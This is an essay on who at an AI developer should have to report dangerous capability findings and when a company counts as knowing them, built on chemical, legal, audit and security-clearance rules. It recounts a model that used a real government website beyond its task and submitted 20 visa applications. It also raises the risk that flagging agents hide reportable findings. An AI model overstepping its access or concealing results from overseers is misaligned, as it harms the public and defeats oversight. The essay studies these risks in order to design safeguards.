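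Junior lawyers have a much lighter duty. They comply by telling their supervising lawyer, who then takes on the duty to report upwards. If the supervisor does nothing, the junior lawyer may go higher but is not obliged to. This seems a sensible model for an evaluation engineer. AI developers would also do well to copy the requirement to reply to the person who reported, because an engineer who never hears back cannot tell whether anyone assessed the finding.

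### Auditors

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which applies to outside auditors, puts the duty on the accounting firm rather than the individual accountant. The threshold in the U.S. Code is low, since the duty begins when the firm "detects or otherwise becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act" has or may have occurred, even if the act seems to have no material effect on the accounts.

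The audit firm must work out whether an illegal act is likely to have happened and how it could affect the accounts. It must tell management and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. Most cases should end there. The firm must report its conclusions to the board if the act is material, management and the board have failed to deal with it, and the failure is serious enough that the firm would have to change its standard report or resign.

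The company then has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one further business day to give the SEC its own report. An auditor that resigns must still send the report. The SEC can impose a civil penalty on an auditor that wilfully fails to send the report, and on anyone else who caused the failure. In return, nobody can privately sue the auditor over what the report contains.

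This procedure gives the company the first chance to report and uses the auditor as a check. It would suit the outside organizations that test models for developers. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that California's legislators removed protection for such evaluators from the bill at the last minute, and that nondisclosure agreements can stop them from telling a regulator or even the developer's own board about a danger. A rule like Section 10A would require evaluators to tell both the board and the regulator if the developer did nothing.

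Personal duties can extend to junior staff. Laws on child abuse, for example, often require individual teachers and doctors to report suspicions, and the US rule on chemical risks combines a company duty with a personal one. The nuclear, legal and auditing rules, however, do not require any junior employee to contact the government. AI legislators can also borrow only so much from them, because lawyers and auditors look for breaches of law, and nuclear officers for failures to meet legal or technical requirements. A capability finding may involve neither, so whoever has the duty must judge whether the result is important without such a standard.

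### Do duties make people report?

*The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) is the best-known comparison. It covers four legal mechanisms: money for those who report, protection for them, a duty to report, and liability. Feldman and Lobel ran a series of experimental surveys on a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to learn how each mechanism would interact with a person's own motivation to act.

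In some cases in the study, offering a reward led to less reporting of illegal conduct. One explanation the researchers explore is crowding out, in which payment weakens a moral motive that was already strong enough. Duties do not carry that particular risk, since they appeal to obligation rather than gain. The study also found differences between women and men. In *Women and Whistleblowing*, Tilton (2018) drew on the study and related research to argue that adding a duty to a whistleblower law could lead more women to report.

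This evidence favors duties, but it should not persuade a legislator by itself. Feldman and Lobel also discuss a "holier-than-thou effect", the tendency of people to think themselves more ethical than others, which is a reason to discount people's predictions about their own courage. Tilton warned against applying general conclusions about employees to professionals in one industry. She was writing about finance, where misconduct is at least easier to recognize than a dangerous capability.

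ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes a study in which Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg gave fraud scenarios to 166 graduate accounting students. The students thought a report more likely when the whistleblower would receive a reward, and less likely when the fraud was too small to qualify for the reward programme. A reporting duty with a threshold might similarly discourage reports of lesser findings, if staff took the threshold as an official statement that those findings do not matter. This drawback of a precise threshold would be a good reason to set the internal threshold lower than the one for telling the government.

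*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which people made more reports, both truthful and fraudulent, when protection for whistleblowers was easy to obtain. The fraudulent reports weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate. A duty that produced many poor reports could plausibly weaken an AI agency's incentive to investigate too, even if nobody was lying.

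Rewards would be difficult to use for capability findings. Tilton explains that the Dodd-Frank Act pays financial whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the monetary sanction that results from their information. A capability finding will often lead to no sanction, so there would be no money to share. The practical options are therefore duties, protection, or both. The evidence above indicates that a duty probably helps somewhat, but not how many more findings an AI developer's staff would report.

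### Objections to a personal duty

Companies might use a personal duty to blame junior staff. After a disaster, a developer could point to the engineer who saw an early result and said nothing, while the executives who set the testing budget claimed ignorance. Junior staff who do speak may suffer socially, as Wellman and colleagues found, which makes their position worse. The nuclear rule avoids shifting blame to juniors by binding only people with executive authority, and the lawyers' rule largely avoids it by letting juniors pass the matter to a supervisor. Under a sensible AI rule, engineers would comply by telling the designated official, who decides what the company reports to the government. The rule should also entitle them to a dated receipt as proof. Lawyers may already use their own reports to show that they complied.

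A duty on individual staff would require some employees to incriminate themselves, such as an engineer who discovers a capability by running a test that company policy or the law prohibits. In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not companies, so a duty on the company mostly avoids this problem. For individuals, the law could bar prosecutors and employers from using a required report against the person who made it. Most findings will not need that protection because they describe a model's behavior, not an engineer's wrongdoing.

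The more serious worry is that a frightened employee will report a result before anyone has repeated it. The nuclear rule deals with this by separating the evaluation from the notice, but its timetable is slow for AI. It allows 60 days for evaluation, five working days to inform an officer and two days to contact the regulator. The total is about 69 days, nearly half of the AI Security Institute's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks. A shorter evaluation period with an early interim report would be better. Staff could then bring rough observations to the designated official at once, and the company would have a fixed time to check them.

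Staff may also avoid learning about capabilities if the duty to report begins with knowledge, especially if the penalty applies only to those who "knowingly and consciously" stay silent. Managers may help keep them uninformed. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Zheng and Nan in which a manager finds a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it externally. In the model, managers share the information when incentives to blow the whistle are moderate, but overly strong incentives can reduce whistleblowing because of what managers choose to tell workers. Zheng and Nan studied rewards, but a harsh personal duty to report to the government would give managers much the same reason to withhold findings from engineers.

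A personal duty can't fix this alone, so the company also needs a duty to look for reportable capabilities and pass on what it finds. Section 10A requires audits to include procedures for detecting certain illegal acts, and the nuclear rule requires firms to evaluate problems and inform their officers. An equivalent rule for AI would require companies to run a minimum set of capability evaluations and ensure the results reach the designated official.

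Vie (2020) objects more broadly that a formal duty to report research misconduct is too demanding for researchers, even if one judges by consequences alone. The argument is strongest when reporting means accusing a colleague. A staff member who tells a designated official that a model passed a test accuses nobody, although the report may still annoy people who want to release the model.

A duty to report internally works only if the official who receives the reports is willing to listen. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) cites a field study by Soltes of almost 250 firms, in which 20% of attempts to report misconduct met at least one obstacle, such as a bounced email or a disconnected phone line. A law that punishes staff for failing to use an internal channel should first require the company to show that the channel works.

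### Does SB 53 leave the burden on individuals?

Ganz and Koch think California has put the heaviest responsibility "on the wrong shoulders". On their reading, developers need not disclose the details of a particular risk in a released model, update their risk assessment when they discover a new risk, or do anything about it until harm has occurred. Any warning to the state before then has to come from an employee. The law does not clearly define which employees may give that warning, and those who do may be risking their careers.

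They also doubt that the state could respond well. They cite a survey of frontier laboratory staff by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article does not give the number of respondents, so this result may reflect a small group.

The complaint about the burden seems right, at least for findings that fit none of the law's incident categories, but it supports a stronger company duty rather than a personal duty to contact the government. If California ordered the same employees to report to the state, they would face the same career risk and could also be penalized for silence. Ganz and Koch want the Office of Emergency Services to set detailed requirements for developers' assessments, so that the companies have to identify and report the risks themselves. Requiring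 staff to inform a designated company official would fit that approach, because the company would receive the findings and the official would be responsible for deciding what to tell the state. Employees would still need their existing right to go to the Attorney General, in case the official receives a serious finding and does nothing.

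## When does a company count as knowing what one employee has found?

A company should count as knowing about a finding as soon as it reaches any employee who can see why it matters. US chemical regulators have taken that position since 1978, and they let employees meet their own duty to report by telling a designated official. The same rule would suit most capability findings, but it would work much less well for results produced by AI agents, because employees may not have seen them.

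### How the answer moves the deadline

Companies know things only through people, so a law that depends on a company's knowledge needs a rule about whose knowledge counts. Lawyers call this attribution. The AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a developer seven days to report from the date it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred, but it does not specify whose knowledge or belief counts as the developer's.

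Suppose an evaluator sees an unreleased model complete a simulated network attack, and an executive first hears about it three weeks later. If the evaluator's knowledge counts, the report is due one week after the test, and the company is already two weeks late when the executive hears. If only the executive's knowledge counts, the report is due four weeks after the test. Any further delay in telling the executive would push the deadline back by the same amount, so the company could in effect choose its own deadline by controlling how quickly findings reach executives.

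Counting everybody's knowledge as the company's, on the other hand, would be too broad. A contractor who labels transcripts might scroll past the successful attack without recognizing it, and the company could hardly report something no one had understood.

American courts often treat an employer as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so if a reporting rule doesn't say when a company counts as knowing, a judge might well apply that principle. But the judge would rule years later, and the evaluator and her manager need to know whether the company counts as knowing in the week of the finding.

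The White House now has the same problem. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process, which will also have to specify the point from which "immediately" is measured.

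### The chemical rule

The fullest existing answer concerns section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which took effect on 1 January 1977. It applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical and "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. That person must "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless they know that EPA already has adequate information.

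This duty is more like a duty to report capabilities than incidents, because an animal test can trigger it before the chemical has hurt anybody.

EPA's *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978) treats a business as having obtained any information that an officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance of that information" has obtained. Some companies had asked whether this depended on rank or on knowledge, and EPA answered that it covered many ordinary employees as well as fairly senior officers. The reporting period therefore starts when a toxicologist reads a tumour count, but presumably not when a clerk files the same page.

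EPA treats people as knowing whatever a prudent person in their position could reasonably be expected to know. This is meant to stop a manager from delaying the reporting deadline by telling the toxicologist not to open the results. EPA's frequent questions page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, adds that companies need not search for information or make extraordinary efforts to get it, but that negligence and intentional avoidance are no excuse.

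### What commenters objected to

EPA published a draft in September 1977 that applied to both companies and the employees who understood the information. It received more than 100 written comments from companies, trade associations, unions, environmental groups and government agencies.

Some commenters argued that Section 8(e) doesn't cover employees, because an employee does not "manufacture" a chemical and the section's phrase for who must report clearly means a business elsewhere in the act. They also thought EPA should read the section strictly because breaking it can be a crime. EPA replied that different sections have different purposes, and that employees who can recognize a serious risk have a legitimate responsibility to report it. EPA didn't really answer the point about criminal penalties. A legislature writing an AI law could avoid the dispute by naming employees in the statute.

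Others said a personal duty was unwise even if lawful, for much the same reasons that favour a company duty for AI developers. EPA accepted most of their points.

Consultants and independent laboratories asked to be left out. EPA agreed that they had no duty to report and that their clients did.

Another comment pointed out that a company can have information for some time before anyone understands what it implies, a problem that matters a great deal for AI. Commenters wanted "obtains" to mean that the company both has the information and is aware of its importance. EPA thought its phrase about appreciating significance already covered this. It conceded that some information would have to be evaluated before its full meaning became clear, and expected good company procedures to speed that up.

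### The designated official and the four conditions

Under the final policy, a company can take over its employees' duty to report to EPA. An employee who has told the designated official has done what the law requires, as long as the company has set up a procedure, publicized it internally and actually put it into practice. The procedure must meet four conditions:

1. It specifies what information officers and employees must submit.
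2. It explains how to prepare a submission and which company official should receive it.
3. It notes the federal penalties for failing to report.
4. It includes a way of promptly telling the employee, in writing, what the company did with the submission and whether it went to EPA. If it did not, the company must also tell the employee of their right to report to EPA themselves, which TSCA protects.

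The fourth condition is the most valuable, because someone who understands the finding will learn if the company withholds it and can send it anyway. Officials will probably also refuse less casually if they have to explain each refusal in writing to the person best able to challenge it.

At a company with no such procedure, employees may still tell their superiors, but they remain personally responsible until EPA has the information.

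Even when a company has the procedure, its president, chief executive and any other officers with authority over its reporting remain personally liable for making sure that the information reaches EPA. That liability can be civil, criminal or both, according to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*.

### What changed in 2003

EPA revised the policy and republished it in full in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's official journal. It kept the attribution rule but changed the deadline. In 1978, EPA had interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days. The new limit was 30 calendar days, except for emergencies such as a dangerous spill, which companies should report by telephone as soon as they know of them. Companies had asked for more time, and EPA's experience of handling reports suggested that this would do no harm. Federal paperwork rules also discourage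 agencies from demanding a written response in fewer than 30 days.

In the Monday example, the 1978 limit would have expired on the day the executive heard, and the 2003 limit nine days later. A seven-day limit that starts when the executive hears expires on day 28, only two days earlier than EPA's 30-day limit, which starts when the evaluator knows. Legislators who argue over the length of a deadline without settling whose knowledge counts as the company's may be neglecting the more important question.

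EPA also softened its language between 1978, when it wrote that a company's procedure "must" meet the four conditions, and 2003, when it wrote "should". The 2003 document is guidance, and EPA stated that it binds neither companies nor the agency, although the statutory duty itself is binding. A company could therefore contest the attribution rule in court. Anyone copying the rule for AI should put it in the statute or in a binding regulation.

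A smaller change affects outside testers. The 1978 policy made a company responsible for finding out what its officers and employees had learned, and the 2003 version added its "agents", people or firms that act on its behalf. A hired laboratory still has no duty of its own to tell EPA, but a client that leaves the laboratory's results unread for months would find it harder to claim ignorance.

### Has the rule worked?

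The rule did not get everything to EPA on time, and companies evidently held on to some findings despite having a procedure for passing them upwards. In 1991 the agency invited companies to search their files for information they should already have reported, and it published a schedule of penalties for late reports, with a cap on each company's total. EPA announced the final settlements in October 1996 and collected the penalties.

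Courts and tribunals have said little about section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. National Law Review's *Environmental Appeals Board Issues Major Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) 8(e) Decision* (2015) describes the Elementis case, decided 38 years after the section took effect, as perhaps the first reported decision to examine liability under it at such length.

Elementis Chromium did not give EPA an epidemiological study of hexavalent chromium completed in 2002. EPA argued that the company should have reported it, and an administrative law judge imposed a penalty of $2,571,800, more than twice California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. EPA's Environmental Appeals Board reversed the decision on 13 March 2015. It held that Elementis did not have to submit the study, because EPA already knew that hexavalent chromium causes lung cancer and the study corroborated that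 effect.

The outcome depended on what the study added, and nobody had to decide which employee's knowledge counted. The case therefore gives an AI legislator little evidence of how well the attribution rule would work in a dispute. It does show that a company can be right to withhold something its regulator wants, though the ruling came about 13 years after the study.

### The same rule at an AI developer

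Congress could leave some details of an AI version to the Secretary of Commerce. The House text of the AI Incident Reporting Act would direct the Secretary to "minimize unnecessary ambiguity" in reporting, and the Secretary could reasonably treat attribution as one of those ambiguities.

Suppose the Secretary adopted EPA's rule and kept the bill's seven-day period. On Monday the evaluator sees the model complete the attack. Judging such results is her job, so the developer now counts as knowing, and the seven days begin. That afternoon she sends the designated official the transcript, the model version and the test settings, which ends her personal duty.

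Over the next few days the official has the test repeated and asks whether other teams have seen anything similar. By the following Monday the official has filed a report or decided not to, and tells the evaluator in writing. If the official decides not to file, the message also explains how she can send the finding to the Department of Commerce herself. The deadline does not change when the executive hears about the finding in the fourth week. But an executive who was in charge of reporting and let the evaluator's message sit unread would be personally liable.

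Seven days is a tight deadline. EPA estimated that it takes an average of 27 hours to prepare an initial notice and five to prepare a follow-up. The bill's provision for early reports with incomplete facts would make the deadline easier to meet.

Developers would object, fairly, that they could break the law because one evaluator forgot to send an email. But the company is much better placed than the government to prevent such lapses, through training and reminders. A regulator could reduce the fine for a developer whose procedure was otherwise sound. That would be better than starting the reporting period later, which would reward developers whose internal reporting is slow.

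It may also be harder to identify who is "capable of appreciating" a finding. Most engineers at a frontier developer would recognize a successful network attack, but far fewer could tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus went beyond what a textbook offers. Whether the reporting period begins might therefore depend on which employee reads the transcript.

### Results that are ambiguous until repeated

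EPA does not let companies wait for certainty before reporting. Information can reasonably support a conclusion well before it proves it, and preliminary results from unfinished studies can count. But if a weaker kind of evidence, such as a result from cells in a dish, would not reasonably support a conclusion of substantial risk by itself, the 1978 policy lets the company consider whether other information backs it up before reporting. AI tests also vary in how much they show. A high score on a multiple-choice virology exam is weak evidence that a model can help make a weapon, while a completed attack on a simulated network shows the relevant skill fairly directly.

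AI results vary more than that comparison suggests, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model completes the attack in one of ten independent attempts, and its chance of success is constant, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Ten successes in 100 attempts would narrow the interval to about 5% to 18%.

The company doesn't need that precision before it reports. An attacker can try repeatedly, and a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. The company first needs to know whether the one success was genuine, which staff can often check in a day or two by reading the logs. The reporting deadline should therefore run from the first apparently genuine success, and the company can explain in its report that nobody has repeated it yet.

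EPA also accepts voluntary "For Your Information" submissions, which companies sometimes use when they are unsure whether their evidence supports a conclusion of substantial risk. An AI agency could offer the same option, with no penalty if the result later proved wrong.

Some results look unremarkable until later evidence shows why they matter. An engineer might see an odd transcript in March and understand it only in May, after a second test. EPA's 2003 guidance covers a similar problem with old data on contamination. It requires a company to report such data if new information prompts a review and the old and new evidence together meet the reporting standard. Under that approach, the AI developer's time to report would start running in May.

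### Findings spread over several teams

EPA's 1978 policy includes an example of two pieces of evidence that become reportable when combined. A group of workers exposed to a chemical feels dizzy, and preliminary experiments show that the chemical disrupts the nervous system. A doctor who knows only about the dizziness may reasonably see nothing to report.

The attribution rule works badly when information is split between staff, because it depends on an employee who can appreciate the information's significance. If the company doctor has half the information and the laboratory has the other half, there may be no such employee. EPA holds the company responsible for becoming aware of what its staff have learned, but that does not set a clear start date for the 30 days.

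AI developers could easily have the same problem. One team might find that a model can locate flaws in widely used software but can rarely exploit them. Another might find that the model, given different tools, can write a working attack from a description of a flaw. Together the two results suggest that it could carry out an attack from start to finish. It seems too harsh for the law to add up everything employees know, because the seven days would then begin when the second team got its result, even though no one at the company had put the two together.

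A better rule would start the reporting period when both results reach the designated official, and would also require each team to submit partial findings within a day or two. A developer could not then gain time by keeping its teams apart, because a late internal submission would break the rule. The official would need access to results from every team, including those on secret projects. Developers will not like that, but without it nobody would be able to notice the combination.

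### Findings that no person has read

EPA's rule assumes that a person obtains the information. AI developers increasingly give research to AI agents, which run experiments, analyse the results and choose what to try next. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also does not measure how many results go unread, since people supervise the work and may look at everything important. But with the share growing this fast, some capability findings will probably sit in a log for a while before any employee reads them.

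An episode at Anthropic shows how a reporting deadline could depend on what counts as company knowledge. According to Hoefer, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form could not load it, so it found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself and disclosed it in October. This was more an incident than a capability finding, but it raises the same question of when the company knew. If a log entry counted as company knowledge, a 30-day deadline for reporting the first applications would have passed by the end of June. If a person had to read the entry first, the 30 days would not start until someone did.

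Neither answer is satisfactory. If a developer knew only what a human had read, it would benefit from not looking, and it would count as knowing less about its models as it handed more of its research to them. If every log entry counted as knowledge, a developer would be liable for anything buried in a huge number of transcripts. The 2003 reference to "agents" doesn't resolve this, because EPA was writing about people and firms, and a court would be unlikely to extend the term to software.

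EPA's prudent-person test is a better starting point. In 1978 the agency wanted to spare companies from searching through historical records, which meant paying people to read paper files. An AI developer can have another model search its transcripts at far lower cost, so the law can reasonably expect more of developers. It could require them to have their research agents flag any result that appears to meet the reporting criteria and send the flag to the designated official. The reporting period would start when the flag arrives, whether or not the official opens it. If no agent flagged a result, the developer would still count as knowing it if a reasonable search would have found it.

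The AI systems that would flag results may be judging their own abilities or those of a closely related model. They could miss a reportable finding or, in the worst case, hide it. Developers would therefore need people to read random samples of the unflagged results. If these samples repeatedly contained reportable findings, the developer could no longer claim that its search was reasonable.

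## Which roles and levels of access should carry the duty?

The duty should be based on access, so any employee or contractor who can use an unreleased model or read its raw test results should have to report certain findings inside the company. How much the law expects them to recognize should depend on their expertise, and whether they must report to the government should depend on their authority. Outside evaluators need a separate duty. Anthropic and OpenAI have let some in since September 2026, but the terms made public so far cover only what evaluators may publish, not what they must tell a government.

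### Four ways to choose

A legislator could decide who must report by job title, access to unreleased models or raw results, expertise to interpret a result, or authority to act on it. The judgements in this table are rough because titles and permissions differ between companies.

| | Job title (a list of safety jobs) | Access | Expertise | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
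| Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Training engineers | Probably not | Yes | In some subjects | No |
| Security staff | Depends on the wording | If they can read the logs | For cyber findings | Rarely |
| Product staff | No | If they use unreleased models | Rarely | No |
| Managers | Some | Usually | Depends on their background | Senior ones |
| Directors | No | Rarely, as they mostly see summaries | Rarely | Yes |
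| Contractors | Not if the law covers only employees | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Outside evaluators | No | Within an agreed scope | Yes | No |

A list of job titles is the easiest rule to follow, because staff know on their first day whether they have a duty. But the company chooses the titles, and a list of safety jobs leaves out a product engineer who notices a reportable capability by chance. Defining the duty by function instead can be unclear. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's "covered employee" might mean a few people on the safety team or a large share of the staff. It also notes that frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so a rule limited to employees would miss some of the people most likely to find such a capability.

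A duty based on access would cover those contractors, and a company can usually check who has access from its own computer records. But it would also cover people with no reason to read test results, such as an administrator who can open every folder, and it would miss anyone who only hears about a result in conversation.

Expertise is the fairest criterion because nobody has to report something they could not have understood. The US chemical rule uses a version of it. But nobody can list the experts in advance, because who counts as one depends on the finding. A company could also avoid the duty by sending results to people who can't interpret them.

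A duty based on authority would fall on the few people who can order a repeat test, delay a release or write to a regulator. They should answer for the company's report, but they are rarely the first to know about a finding. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might run a single project to build AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks. She would require the technical teams working directly with the models to report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. Private developers could also have staff report to several recipients, which makes it harder for one manager to withhold a finding.

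### How developers restrict access

A capability finding can lead a developer to tighten security. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic updated its responsible scaling policy, which ties its precautions to what its models can do. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* explains that Anthropic would add protections before release if testing showed that a model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. The company would respond similarly if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If those protections limit who can use the model, fewer staff will be able to study it just when its capabilities matter most.

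The terms that developers offer outside evaluators are more recent evidence of what they consider sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Even METR, the evaluator it trusts most, can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. OpenAI bases its assessors' access on what each evaluation needs, which can include saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

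These terms don't show what an ordinary engineer at either company can access. But a company that shares information with invited evaluators project by project probably restricts many of its own staff in a similar way.

There are good reasons to limit access to capability results, since a spy could bribe anyone who has it and a thief could steal their laptop. But limiting access also means fewer people can raise an alarm. Suppose 200 people can see a worrying result and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 98%. If only ten people can see it, the chance drops to about 18%. A duty that raised each person's chance to 30% would bring it back up to about 97%, so a duty helps more on a secret project than on an open one.

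In practice, the ten people would not act independently. They probably share a manager, who may want the model released on time, and a team of ten offers little anonymity to someone who reports. The company's culture would also affect all of them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If these allegations are right, a rule that relied on the few people closest to OpenAI's management would have been weak.

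The law could require developers to let at least two people outside a secret project's chain of management read its results. The designated official would be one, and an internal auditor could be the other. Developers would not have to open the project to everybody.

### Insider lists

Article 18 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation already requires companies whose shares or bonds trade on European markets to record who has access to inside information, which is roughly unpublished news that would move the price. The rule is meant to stop people from trading on that information.

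Under the December 2024 text on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, a company must list everyone who works for it and has access to inside information. The list covers employees as well as advisers, accountants and others whose tasks give them access. Firms acting on the company's behalf must keep their own lists. Each entry gives the person's identity, the reason for listing them, and the date and time they gained access. The company must update the list promptly when somebody gains or loses access, keep it for at least five years, and give it to the regulator as soon as possible on request.

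The company must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that each person acknowledges their legal duties in writing and knows the penalties. Member states must set the maximum fine for breaking these rules at €1 million or more for companies and €500,000 or more for individuals.

AI legislators should copy the insider list as a record of who has access, but not the duty to keep quiet that comes with it. A regulator could use a list of everyone with access to an unreleased model to decide whom to interview, and the times of access would help establish when a finding first reached someone who could understand it. A written acknowledgement of the duty to report would also ensure that even a contractor on a three-week assignment had heard of it.

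The list could be too long to be useful if most of a developer's staff use an unreleased model in their daily work. On EU markets for smaller firms, companies may normally list only people whose function or position gives them regular access. For an AI developer, that rule would leave out occasional users who notice something by chance. A better compromise would be to name everyone with access to raw results and cover ordinary users of the model with a general notice. The list would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the developer should keep it and hand it over only when a regulator asks.

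### Security clearances

People with US security clearances have a duty to report that depends on their access. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out the rules in *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3, 2017). The directive covers people who can see classified information or who hold a sensitive position, and it expressly includes contractors, subcontractors, experts and consultants.

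All of them must report certain facts about themselves, such as unofficial foreign travel and contact with foreign intelligence services. People with access to Secret information must also report arrests, bankruptcy, and attempts to get classified information out of them. At Top Secret level, the list also includes foreign bank accounts, marriage, and unusual gains of $10,000 or more.

The directive also requires them to report signs of trouble in other clearance holders, including unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse, criminal conduct and misuse of government computers. The U.S. Army's *SEAD 3 reporting requirements aid security, counterintelligence efforts* tells staff that reporting "is not discretionary". Those who don't report can lose their clearance, and often their job with it.

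ODNI's slide briefing *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* gives one reason for the duty. After several espionage cases, co-workers said they had noticed unusual behaviour but had not known how to report it, or to whom. SEAD 3 therefore requires training on reporting when people start and every year afterwards, and has them report only to the agency that sponsors their clearance. The briefing doesn't show that more people now report, but the problem is inexpensive to fix, and AI developers could fix it the same way.

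Two other features would suit AI developers. The duty grows with access, so the people who see the most have to report the most. The penalty is loss of access, which is quick and works on contractors as well as employees. A developer could use this penalty to remove somebody who reports too much, so an independent person should have to approve any loss of access for breaking the reporting rule.

Requiring AI staff to report on colleagues would be a mistake in most cases. SEAD 3 requires reports of suspected mental health problems that may affect a person's ability to protect secrets, and of anything that "raises doubts" about whether a person should keep their clearance. A similar rule for AI staff would make engineers wary of one another when they need to discuss strange results openly. Staff should have to report what models do, and the only thing they should have to report about colleagues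 is that a finding has not reached the designated official when it should have.

### A scheme in five tiers

The author devised the following scheme, which no law or developer uses. It classifies contractors by what they see, regardless of who pays them.

| Tier | What they see | What they must report | To whom | What discharges the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional users: product staff, transcript graders, others who use an unreleased model | Single outputs, often without the test settings | Anything resembling a short list of examples, such as a model taking over a computer | Designated official | Sending a short form and getting a dated receipt |
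| Testers: evaluators, red-teamers, training engineers, security staff who read logs | Raw results and transcripts | Any apparently genuine success at a listed dangerous task, and partial results that might matter in combination | Designated official, with a copy to internal audit | Sending the transcript, model version and settings |
| Managers of those teams | Results from several tests or teams | Links between results, and anything their staff found that has not reached the official | Designated official, or the board if the official fails to act | Getting written confirmation that the recipient has it |
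| Responsible officers: designated official, executives in charge of reporting, directors | Everything that staff submit, including results from secret projects (directors see summaries and decisions not to report) | Findings that meet the legal test | Government | Making sure the report reaches the government, or recording why the finding falls short and telling the person who found it |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever their agreement allows | Serious findings that the company has not reported | The board, then the government | Getting a copy of the company's report, or sending their own |

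Occasional users are given a list of examples because they can't be expected to judge how important a finding is. A grader needs to recognize that a model has taken over a computer, but doesn't need to know whether other models can do the same. Testers have to use more judgement, and only the responsible officers have to apply the legal test.

The scheme includes directors because they can overrule an executive who wants to withhold a finding. They would need to see every decision not to report, since a summary of filed reports alone would omit the decisions they might need to overrule.

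### Following one finding

Suppose a staffing agency pays a contractor to grade an unreleased model's answers to programming questions. One question is why a program keeps crashing. The model answers that the crash reveals a security flaw, and adds an unrequested piece of short code that uses the flaw to take control of the computer. The contractor runs the code on a test machine and it works.

He is an occasional user, and taking over a computer is on his list of examples, so he sends the designated official a form with the question number and a copy of the answer. His duty ends when he gets the receipt. Two ordinary obstacles could have stopped him. His contract might forbid him to discuss the work with anyone except the agency, so the law should override it. If he earns a fee per answer, he loses money while filling in the form, so the developer should pay for his time.

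The official passes the answer to an evaluator who specializes in cyberattacks. She finds no public record of the flaw and repeats the question 20 times. The model produces working attack code four times. As a tester, she has to send the official these results with the model version and settings.

Her manager also oversees a secret project in which a newer version of the model has been finding flaws in similar software. The manager may be the first person to see both sets of results, and has to tell the official about the connection. The official should have access to the secret project anyway, but might not have read the relevant file.

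Under a seven-day rule like the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act, the company's seven days would start no later than when the contractor's form arrives. The official reports to the government within the week and writes to the contractor, whose assignment may have ended by then. If the official decides not to report, the contractor and the evaluator both learn of the decision and can go to the government themselves.

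The other criteria would have handled this finding less well. Neither a list of safety jobs nor a rule based on authority would have given the contractor a duty to report it. Under an expertise rule, his duty would have depended on whether a programmer who grades answers should recognize a serious security flaw, and he might reasonably have misjudged that.

### Contractors and outside evaluators today

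Current law gives contractors and outside evaluators little protection. The Institute for Law & AI explains that California's whistleblower protections, including those in SB 53, cover employees but not contractors. A contractor who works full time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court that they count as an employee, but a grader on a short assignment probably could not. Outside evaluators, whom legislators dropped from the bill, are unprotected even when they help with a government investigation.

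A developer can retaliate against an evaluation company by not hiring it again. A duty to report helps evaluators as well as the government, because if every evaluator has to report the same kinds of finding, a developer gains nothing by switching to another.

Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the government place its own auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Unlike in the 2024 proposal, the developer chooses the evaluators and negotiates the terms.

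### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

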